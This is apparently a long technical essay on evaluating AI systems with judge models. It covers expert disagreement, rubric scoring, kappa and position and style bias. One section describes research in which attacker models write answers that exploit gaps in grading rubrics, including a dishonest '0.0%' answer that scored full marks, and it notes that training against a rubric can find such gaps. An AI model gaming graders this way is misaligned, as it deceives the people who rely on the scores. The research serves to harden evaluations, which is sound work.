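The team gave 19 language models pairs of proposals and asked for the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher after discussion. It averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the original question. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

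With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of 5.2 points, so nearly all of these results are compatible with guessing. Even the 60% could be chance, because if 19 models all guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about half the time. Better evidence for Fable 5 is that its score rose with the amount of reasoning it did, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

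The ranking of the models is not stable. When the team asked the models for their own opinions instead of a prediction about a researcher, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and overtook Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, also reached 62%, apparently because it did well on the few proposals that recur across many pairs. An evaluator who used either ranking to pick a judge model would be choosing largely on noise.

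Reversing the order of the proposals changed the probabilities from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max by 25 percentage points on average, the largest change of any model. Part of this was inconsistency, since its probabilities also changed by 16 points when it was asked again in the same order. Fable 5's changed by 4 points in both cases. Averaging over both orders removes the bias towards one position, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

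The models also gave too much weight to the question printed above the proposals, although they had the same instructions as the researchers. When both proposals in a pair were written for the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 matched only 31% of the labels on same-question pairs, and 47% once the team hid the question. Hiding it raised agreement with the labels by an average of 17 points across five leading models. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only 18 such pairs, but the justifications also suggest that the models gave the question too much weight.

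The comparison with people is somewhat uneven, because researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model worked alone. General ability seems to have helped little. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51% and 48%, were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

### Majority vote, adjudication and the full distribution

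TASTE discards most disputed cases. An evaluator who has to grade every output can't do that, so they need to decide what a judge model should match when experts disagree.

Evaluators usually settle disagreements between graders by majority vote, which makes the most common answer the label. They can also use adjudication, where a senior expert reads the graders' reasons and rules on each disputed case. Or they can keep the full distribution of answers. If six of ten experts accepted a reply, for example, evaluators can check whether the judge model accepts it about 60% of the time when asked repeatedly.

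These methods can rank judge models differently. Suppose ten experts say whether each of four medical replies is acceptable, and two judge models grade each reply 20 times.

| Reply | Accepted by experts | Accepted by judge X | Accepted by judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10% |

By majority vote, experts accept replies A, B and C and reject D. Judge X's usual answer matches the majority on all four replies, while judge Y's matches on two, because Y rejects B and C slightly more than half the time. Compared with the full distribution of expert votes, however, X is off by an average of 25 percentage points and Y by 7.5. If a specialist then adjudicates B and C and rejects both for leaving out a danger sign, Y matches all four labels and X matches two.

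The best method depends on what the grades are for. If the judge model will be used to block replies that most experts would reject, X is better. For reporting how often experts accept the system's replies, Y is better, because the true average is 55% and Y gives 47.5%, while X gives 75%.

Adjudication suits disagreements in which one side has missed something, because the adjudicator can point to the missing line or the forgotten study. It helps little with the researchers who disagreed about novelty, because a ruling would add a third person's taste and hide that the experts were split.

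Keeping every vote still loses information if graders have to pick one answer. In one group, 60% of experts might be sure a reply is fine and 40% sure it is not. In another, everyone might find both answers defensible, and 60% happen to tick "yes". Both groups would produce the same votes. In an earlier draft of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to determine from such votes which answers the graders considered reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Graders need a way to record that both answers seem defensible, such as a "maybe" option that they must choose in that case.

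Ambiguous answer options can change which judge model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five models rate online comments for toxicity and measured how often a filter using each model's ratings would make the same decision to block or allow a comment as one using human ratings. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one option, so nobody knows how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human decision on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, Sonnet fell to 55% and Mistral Small rose to 84%. Choosing the model that agreed most with the majority vote would have selected Sonnet in both cases. The 30% is an assumption and the models are old, but the reversal came entirely from the ambiguous option.

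Guerdan and colleagues also simulated how many ratings each output needs. Decisions based on a single rater differed from those of the whole population on 30% of outputs. Collecting three ratings instead of one improved the choice of judge model more than any other change they tried, but one rating worked as well when the answer options left no ambiguity. Three ratings take three times as much expert time as one, while adding a "maybe" option takes almost no extra time.

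## Writing the rubric and setting up the judge model

The rubric is usually the largest part of the instructions that graders work from. An expert who finds a gap in it can fall back on professional knowledge, but a judge model may give full marks to a bad answer that the rubric doesn't rule out.

### From criteria to a score

In most rubrics for open-ended work, each criterion carries points. Positive points go with things a good output contains, and negative points go with faults. The grader adds up the points for every criterion that describes the output and divides by the highest total an output could earn. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a paper about their free software for grading with rubrics, give the formula

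score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / W₊.

Here w is a criterion's points, v is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and W₊ is the sum of the positive points. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

The table applies this to two replies to the 25-year-old with stabbing chest pain. The criteria follow the physician's description of a safe reply, but the points are invented.

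| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which danger signs call for emergency care | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about shortness of breath | +6 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about recent injury | +4 | No | Yes |
| Reassures the patient because 25 is young | −8 | No | Yes |

The positive points add up to 20. Reply A scores (10 + 6) / 20 = 0.80, and reply B scores (10 + 6 + 4 − 8) / 20 = 0.60. A third reply that said only that 25 is too young for heart trouble would come to −8 / 20 = −0.40, which is raised to 0, the same score as an empty reply.

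Reply B's 0.60 looks like a pass, although the reply contains a sentence that could persuade someone with a clot in the lung to stay at home. If the experts think that fault should make any reply fail, the penalty has to be at least 20 points. Evaluators who care about harm should also report the negative criteria separately, since the cut-off at 0 can give a useless reply and a dangerous one the same score. The points also determine how much a grading mistake changes the score. A wrong verdict on the reassurance criterion moves it by 0.40, twice as much as a wrong verdict on the injury question.

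### Criteria a grader can check

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want every criterion to be atomic (it checks one requirement), self-contained (it states the facts the grader needs) and non-overlapping (no two criteria give credit for the same thing).

Suppose someone merged the three positive criteria above into one worth 20 points. Reply A meets two of the three. A strict grader would give it no points, for a score of 0, and a lenient one would give it all 20, for a score of 1. Agreeing on the strict reading would prevent that disagreement, but the merged criterion would still be more prone to error than separate ones. If a judge model recognises each element 95% of the time, independently, it will credit a complete reply only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. The reply loses 14% of its points on average, compared with 5% under separate criteria.

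The rubric criterion "Names a clot in the lung as a possible cause" is self-contained, because the grader only has to read the response carefully to apply it. "Gives the correct diagnosis" also requires the grader to work out the diagnosis. The expert who wrote the first criterion has already done the medical thinking, so a judge model with modest medical knowledge can apply it.

Experts don't always follow these rules. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces a physician-written HealthBench rubric for someone in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Four of its nine positive criteria, worth 37 of the 75 positive points, concern arranging transport or getting to a better-equipped facility. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, while another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A second reader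 would probably have caught the overlap and the contradiction.

Some requirements remain hard to check even when carefully worded. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade research reports from three AI systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria written by AI researchers. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. They also differed in severity, with one scoring OpenAI's system 0.62 and the other 0.77 on the same reports and rubric. Even with a detailed rubric, then, scores from different judge models aren't interchangeable.

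Judge models also match reference answers exactly less often on graded scales than on yes-or-no questions. On 100 invented chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference answer 87% of the time for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but only 38–58% of the time for four graded qualities such as helpfulness, though it was usually within one step. This comparison doesn't prove that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable in general, because it includes only one such criterion and an exact match is easier with two options than with five.

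### Rubrics written by models

Since expert rubrics can take tens of hours each to write, as in PaperBench, many teams have tried to generate rubrics instead. *RubricHub* (2026) sorts the methods into asking a model for criteria, extracting criteria from human-written documents, and inferring criteria from pairs of outputs where one was preferred. Asking a model requires the least source material.

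Dhole asked Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions and compared them with the ones physicians had written. By an automatic similarity measure, 56% of the criteria in each set had no close match in the other. A judge model then graded the same answers with both sets of rubrics, and the scores correlated at only 0.43. Showing Qwen3-14B physician-written rubrics for 20 similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55, although the new rubrics were more repetitive.

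Dhole attributes the poor results to generic, under-specified criteria, but the generated rubric for the labour question has a more basic fault. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points, such as −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Applied literally, this criterion takes five points from a careful reply. The positive criteria add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so a reply that met all ten would score 0, while one that met only the five positive criteria would score 1.

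Reversed signs may be common in these rubrics. Physicians' answers averaged −0.035 when graded with them, compared with 0.366 when graded with the physician-written rubrics (Dhole did not round negative scores up to 0). Larger models probably make this mistake less often, and a person can check the signs in a minute or two.

A well-formed rubric that measures the wrong thing is harder to notice. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares human and model-generated rubrics for grading short student answers. In one science exercise, the human rubric's criteria were the number and variety of scientific questions a student had written, while the generated rubric's were depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. Both sets of criteria are reasonable, but the model had no information about the exercise's purpose. Replacing the human rubrics with generated ones did not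 consistently preserve grading accuracy.

### Attacking a rubric before using it

Comparing a generated rubric with an expert's doesn't show whether a bad answer could score well on the generated one. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) test this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with 169 questions that nobody can honestly answer from the documents supplied. One question asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, to one decimal place and without hedging. The documents report no prevention trials and contain no such number, so an honest answer has to explain why it can't give one.

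For each question, the test works as follows:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and an honest answer prepared in advance.
4. Opus 5 compares the attacker's answer with a certificate, which lists what an answer may and may not claim given the documents.

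The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and breaks the certificate. In the ivermectin case, a rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. The attacker answered "0.0%" and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the questions. Attackers exploited 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4 mini, with the other models in between. On 45 harder questions, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Attackers never exploited the rubrics based on the certificates on those 45 questions. This is partly expected, because the same certificates decided which answers counted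 as dishonest, but it still suggests that a rubric writer who knows exactly what the evidence supports can close the gaps that attackers exploit.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. The number of exploited rubrics, out of 45, fell from 16 to 10 for Opus 5, from 19 to 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, though chance could easily explain the smallest drop. Results also varied between drafts for the same question. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the hard questions, the attacker could exploit some drafts but not others for 27 questions, so an evaluator who has checked one draft can't assume that the next will be as good.

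The percentages are rough because they depend on which model checks the certificates. The team kept 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed and changed only the checker. The exploited share was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker also reads the rubric, which a system under test normally can't do, though a model trained against a rubric can find the same gaps by trial and error.

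Yang and colleagues developed RubricArmor, a method that uses attacks to repair rubrics. It starts with a rubric that a model wrote directly from the question. An attacker model then writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which a rubric that checks only the city's name would miss. If a separate model confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The process runs for up to seven rounds, or stops after three rounds without an accepted change.

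The team tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was already known to be better. The better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics (counting ties as half), compared with 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best competing method. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

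Language models fill every role in this loop, so a defect that none of them detects will stay in the rubric. For specialist work, a cheap improvement would be to have an expert read a few of the attackers' answers that the rubric passes and say which ones are bad. This is quicker than trying to imagine every possible fault.

### One prompt or several

Evaluators can give the judge model the whole rubric at once or ask about each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend separate questions, because when a judge considers all the criteria together, its general impression may influence each verdict. Separate verdicts also let evaluators see which criteria cause disagreement.

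Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods on four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, answers about biology techniques, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. The methods were:

- a single rubric, with everything in one prompt;
- metaprompting, in which a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail;
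- a list of items, in which the judge checks the experts' required points one at a time;
- criteria decomposition, in which a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria and software sets their weights;
- automatic prompt optimisation, in which software keeps rewriting the prompt to reduce errors on practice examples.

The table gives the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score for GPT-4.1, as a percentage of the scale's range. A smaller gap is better.

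| Work graded | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | – | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | – | 12.2% |
| DNA-ordering logs | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | – | 18.8% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | – | 23.5% | 46.9% |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, and the table shows that the alternatives sometimes did much worse. This is the evidence for the simple method. The report's headline result, that the single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, says little about the choice of method because the gain comes from using better models. It compares the single rubric on stronger models with the same rubric on two weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older open model built for grading.

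Dev and colleagues suspect that decomposition and prompt optimisation both fitted their synthetic practice examples too closely. After optimisation, four different models had the same average error of 18.8% on the DNA logs. The optimised prompt may have led them all to give nearly the same score whatever the log contained.

These results are compatible with the advice to ask about criteria separately. Decomposition did badly when a model invented the smaller criteria, which is a problem with generated rubrics as much as with separate questions. The list of items used points that the experts had written, and on the biology answers its result was within the margin of error of the single rubric's. It also seemed to help weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on those answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. If experts have written a list of criteria, asking about them one by one is reasonable, especially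 with a small judge model. Evaluators should probably not split up an expert-written general description of each score.

Dev and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4.1 with a single rubric took over a thousand times less time and money than the human graders, who were not experts, or over 400 times less money at crowd-worker rates. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with little biology training graded the 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be chance. This small pilot suggests that a judge model can replace untrained graders, but it can't show that one can replace experts. The models were also old by late 2026, and none was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering.

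### The scale and the order

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one side consistently scores higher than the other. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

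This is a fairly weak reason to choose 0–5. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the study doesn't test whether fewer levels are better. The 0–10 scale did best on the MT-Bench questions, and 0–100 did best for judging whether two sentences mean the same. Agreement depended far more on the task than on the scale. On 0–5, it was 0.905 for the sentence task and 0.517 for MT-Bench.

A stronger lesson is to keep the same scale throughout a project. On the MT-Bench questions, agreement between the judge models' scores on different scales averaged only about 0.74, even after conversion to a common range. An evaluator who switched from 0–10 to 0–5 halfway through could mistake the effect of the new scale for a change in the systems.

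In pairwise grading, evaluators also have to choose which output the judge model sees first. To protect against position bias, they usually run each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. A judge that always picked the first output would then produce only ties, and one with a slight bias would produce them mainly on close pairs. The share of changed verdicts also gives a rough measure of the bias. Running both orders doubles the cost of grading, but in the earlier GDPval example the judge model would still cost only a small fraction of what experts do.

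### Giving the judge a reference solution

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge model depends on being given a correct answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how to account for a two-year telephone lease, with full solutions. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and people graded each of the 1,200 responses three times, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The professionals graded the finance responses themselves. The team dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

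Five of the models then acted as judges, using no reference solution, their own solution or a human-written one. The team measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o used its own solution to choose between a right and a wrong response, kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. A human-written solution restored much of the lost agreement.

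Judge models are thus poor at grading answers to questions they can't answer themselves, unless someone gives them the right answer. This limits the technique of having the judge solve the problem first, which had helped GPT-4 grade maths answers. If the judge's own solution is wrong, it may mark a correct response wrong because the two disagree.

On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the team also compared several kinds of reference.

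| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with human graders (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Solution to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

A verified model-written reference solution was nearly as good as a human-written one, and the difference was within the margin of error. A wrong reference was much worse than none. Unchecked references are therefore risky, and errors can be common. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 solutions supplied with MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent.

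A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, graded better with human solutions than GPT-4o did without them. All these models are old, and newer ones could answer many more of the finance questions. But evaluators tend to write new tests around what current models can't do, so a judge model will often have to grade answers to questions it would get wrong.

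### Where an expert hour goes furthest

Each finance question and its solution took about an hour to write, or 160 hours in total, and they can be reused for every model tested later. Expert grades apply only to the responses graded, so each new model's responses would need new grades. If each verdict takes five minutes, which is a guess, three verdicts on each of 160 responses would take 40 hours per model. By the fifth model, grading would have used more expert time than writing the test.

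Experts may not need to write every solution from scratch, because GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. If checking a model's solution takes ten minutes (another guess) and writing a new one takes an hour, experts would need 27 hours to check all 160 and 51 hours to replace the 51 wrong ones. That is 78 hours in total, compared with 160 for writing them all. But an expert might skim a fluent solution and approve a mistake, and the judge would then grade worse than it would with no reference. Experts could guard against this by working out the final answer before they read the model's solution.

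Advice on chest pain has no single correct answer, so the expert's knowledge has to go into the criteria. The best use of a physician's first hour is probably to list the dangerous omissions and false reassurances, state the facts needed to recognise them, and decide which should fail a reply outright. A model can draft the routine criteria, such as whether the reply uses plain language, and the physician can correct them.

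## Testing a judge model against human judgements

A judge model can have a sound rubric and correct reference solutions and still grade badly. To find out, evaluators compare its grades with those of experts on the same outputs, in roughly this order:

1. Decide what result would be good enough to use the judge model, and write it down.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs from the systems that the judge model will grade.
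3. Have several experts label each output separately, without knowing which system produced it, what the other experts decided or what the judge model decided.
4. Measure how often the experts agree with each other.
5. Run the judge model on the same outputs, with the prompt and settings planned for real use.
6. Compare its verdicts with the expert labels.
7. Read the outputs on which they disagree.

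Evaluators should set the threshold before they see the judge model's results, because people who have already seen a result of 85% are likely to decide that 85% is enough. They should also define the threshold in terms of the mistake that matters most. For advice on chest pain, they might require the judge model to catch at least 90% of the replies that experts would fail.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* suggests saving time by having a language model draft the labels and experts correct them. This is reasonable for collecting examples to put in the prompt, but for the labels used to test the judge it would inflate the agreement score, because experts may simply accept the draft.

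The same guide recommends moving on to the judge model only once the experts agree well with each other, and rewriting the rubric if they don't. Rewriting the rubric helps only when its vagueness is causing the disagreement.

Some of the disagreements in step 7 will be the experts' mistakes. Another expert can reread those outputs without knowing which verdicts came from the experts and which from the judge model. This expert should also reread some outputs on which everyone agreed, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the judge model's score but not lower it. If the evaluators then change the prompt, they need fresh labels for the next test, because they fitted the new prompt to the old labels.

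### One table, several measures

Suppose three doctors have marked 200 replies to medical questions as pass or fail, and the majority verdict on each reply is its label. The judge model has graded the same replies.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Experts fail | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The judge model agrees with the experts on 150 + 20 = 170 replies, or 85%. But it would also agree with them fairly often if it handed out its 170 passes at random. Both sides would pass a reply 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and fail it 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 71%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge model covers:

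kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

For medical advice, the most important number in the table is probably the 20 bad replies that the judge model passed. It caught only half of the bad replies, far short of a 90% threshold. Of the 30 replies it failed, 20 (67%) were bad. It also makes the system under test look slightly better than it is, because it passed 85% of replies and the experts passed 80%.

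The next table compares this judge model with one that passes every reply and with a strict one that fails all 40 bad replies but also 48 good ones.

| Measure | Judge in the example | Passes everything | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 85% | 80% | 76% |
| Chance agreement | 71% | 80% | 54% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Bad replies caught | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Good replies wrongly failed | 6% | 0% | 30% |
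| Fail verdicts that are right | 67% | – | 45% |

The kappa of 0 exposes the judge that passes everything, despite its 80% agreement, which is the main reason to report kappa at all.

### When kappa misleads

The strict judge catches every bad reply and the judge in the example catches only half, yet they have the same kappa. Kappa is a single number, so it can't show which mistakes a judge model makes. A hospital would probably prefer the strict judge and have a nurse look at the 88 replies it fails, but a company that blocks failed replies automatically might find the strict judge unusable.

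Kappa also depends on how common bad replies are. Suppose the judge model in the example still catches half of the bad replies and wrongly fails one good reply in 16. If half of all replies were bad, its agreement would be 72% and its kappa 0.44. If only 2% were bad, agreement would rise to 93% and kappa would fall to 0.19. Its error rates on good and bad replies are the same in all these cases, so kappas from test sets with different shares of bad replies aren't comparable.

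A judge model's fail verdicts are also less trustworthy when bad replies are rare. If 2% of replies were bad, only 14% of its fail verdicts would be right, and if 0.1% were bad, only 0.8% would be. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The company uses 21 automated evaluators to flag problems such as risks to students' safety, and at first only 0.6% of their flags were correct.

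The team then required several runs of a judge model to agree before raising a flag, chose a judge model separately for each check, and softened the rubrics. After these changes, 49% of flags were correct. The revised evaluators still caught every case in a set of invented, egregious failures, but that is weak evidence that they catch subtle ones.

### When correlation hides a constant bias

For scores on a scale, many studies report the correlation between the judge model and the experts. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't show whether one set is always lower. If experts give four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two never agree on a score and kappa is −0.23. With a pass mark of 4, the experts pass two replies and the judge model passes one.

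In a similar illustration from *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a judge model that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The first judge model in the chest-pain test had this fault in practice, so it counted too few answers as correct.

A constant bias in the judge model's scores does little harm if evaluators only want to rank systems, because it shifts every system's score by the same amount. The bias matters when they report a pass rate or compare a system with a fixed standard. Evaluators should therefore report the average difference between the judge model's scores and the experts' for each system, alongside any correlation. If the difference varies between systems, the ranking is unreliable too.

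### A test of 21 judge models

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied several of these measures to 21 judge models from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026, using three existing sets of paired answers. "Exact match" in the table is the share of verdicts that match the human label.

| Test set | Pairs | What the label records | Kappa of the 21 judges | Average gap between exact match and kappa |
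|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer people preferred, or a tie | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer was chosen and which rejected | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

The paper's headline finding is that exact match on MT-Bench overstates agreement beyond chance by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge model. The advice to report kappa is sound, but correcting for chance can't explain a gap of that size. From the definition of kappa,

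agreement − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as having three equally common labels (first answer better, second better, tie), which makes chance agreement one third. A judge model with 85% agreement would then have a kappa of 0.78, about 7 points below the raw agreement. The paper gives a kappa of about 0.48 for such a judge model, which would require chance agreement of 71%, as in the example of the 200 medical replies, where four fifths of the labels were the same.

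The two figures probably cover different comparisons. The paper's exact match excludes every pair that people called a tie. Its kappa appears to include them, since the paper's description of chance agreement assumes three labels, though this is not stated explicitly. Results from the original MT-Bench study fit this explanation well. GPT-4's agreement with people there fell from 85% to 66% once ties were included, and 66% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.49. On those figures, dropping ties accounts for about 19 points of the gap and correcting for chance accounts for about 17.

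*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models, partly on MT-Bench, where the gap between agreement and kappa looks more normal. The best configuration there had 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, a gap of 16 points. The gaps in Norman and colleagues' own results are also much smaller on RewardBench, which has no ties to drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an exact match of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.898.

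Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper states that they raise it. If two graders each pass half of all replies, they agree by chance 50% of the time. This rises to 68% if each passes 80% of replies, and to about 90% if each passes 95%. An evaluator should therefore calculate kappa from the same outputs as the agreement figure, instead of subtracting 33 to 41 points from their own result.

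The comparison of rankings is more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three sets. A judge model that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so evaluators should test it on the kind of labels they need it to predict.

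Some of the movement in rank is noise. All 21 judges fall within 14 points of kappa on MT-Bench, and neighbours are less than one point apart on average, while the standard error of each kappa is about 1.5 points, so Llama's fifth place there meant little. The team also switched off or restricted the judges' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so the results may understate what the newer models can do.

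### Auditing for position bias

Evaluators who already run each pair in both orders can use the verdicts to measure position bias. An unbiased judge picks the first output half the time, because every output appears first once and second once. If 100 pairs give 200 verdicts and the judge picks the first output in 138 of them, its position bias is 138/200 − 0.5 = 0.19.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had a bias of this size on MT-Bench, at 0.192. Yet its verdicts hardly changed when Norman and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same pairs. Its repeatability was 0.992 out of 1, the highest in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A repeatability check therefore can't replace a test in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002, so models from the same family can differ widely in bias.

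Evaluators should also count how many pairs get a different verdict when the order of the outputs is swapped, because the average position bias can be close to zero even when many verdicts change. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of 0.020, but it changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with some favouring the first output and some the second. Some of the changes were ordinary inconsistency, since MiniMax was also among the least repeatable judges.

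Judge models often change their verdicts more on harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, while GPT-4o-mini did so on 13% and 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly more stable on JudgeBench. An audit on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence of how a judge model will behave on specialist work.

The order of the answers can also make the agreement figures misleading. RewardBench's standard loading program puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with the labels 100% of the time. Kappa would be 0 even for an excellent judge, because when the labels never vary, the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement. Norman and colleagues avoided both problems by randomizing the order of each pair.

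### Auditing for length and style

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This measure is rather crude because it doesn't hold quality constant. If the shorter answers in a set tended to be better, a judge model biased towards longer answers could still show a correlation close to zero.

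Soumik got a different result using pairs built to test for length bias, in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred the longer answer, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All five preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so they could tell when a shorter answer was missing content.

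The same study found that style biased the judges more than length or position did. Bias scores for style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of answers with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges tested, had scored 0.125 in Norman and colleagues' audit. The two studies used different prompts and answer pairs, and perhaps different definitions of bias. An evaluator can't assume that a judge model's published biases will be the same with another prompt.

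Evaluators can cheaply check whether length or formatting affects a judge model's grades by reusing replies that experts have already labelled. They can add sentences that contain no new information, or turn a paragraph into bullet points, and see how often the judge raises its grade. The expert labels stay valid as long as the content hasn't changed.

Length, formatting and quality are often correlated in ordinary outputs, so it is hard to tell which of them affects the judge model's grades. *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses this with Bayesian generalised linear models. These regression models can estimate several influences on a grade at once, along with the uncertainty in each.

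### May the judge replace a person?

Agreement figures leave open how good is good enough. One way to answer is to ask whether the judge model does at least as well as one more expert would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs. With three doctors, it works as follows:

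1. Leave out one doctor.
2. For each reply, see how many of the other two doctors gave the same label as the judge model, and how many gave the same label as the doctor left out.
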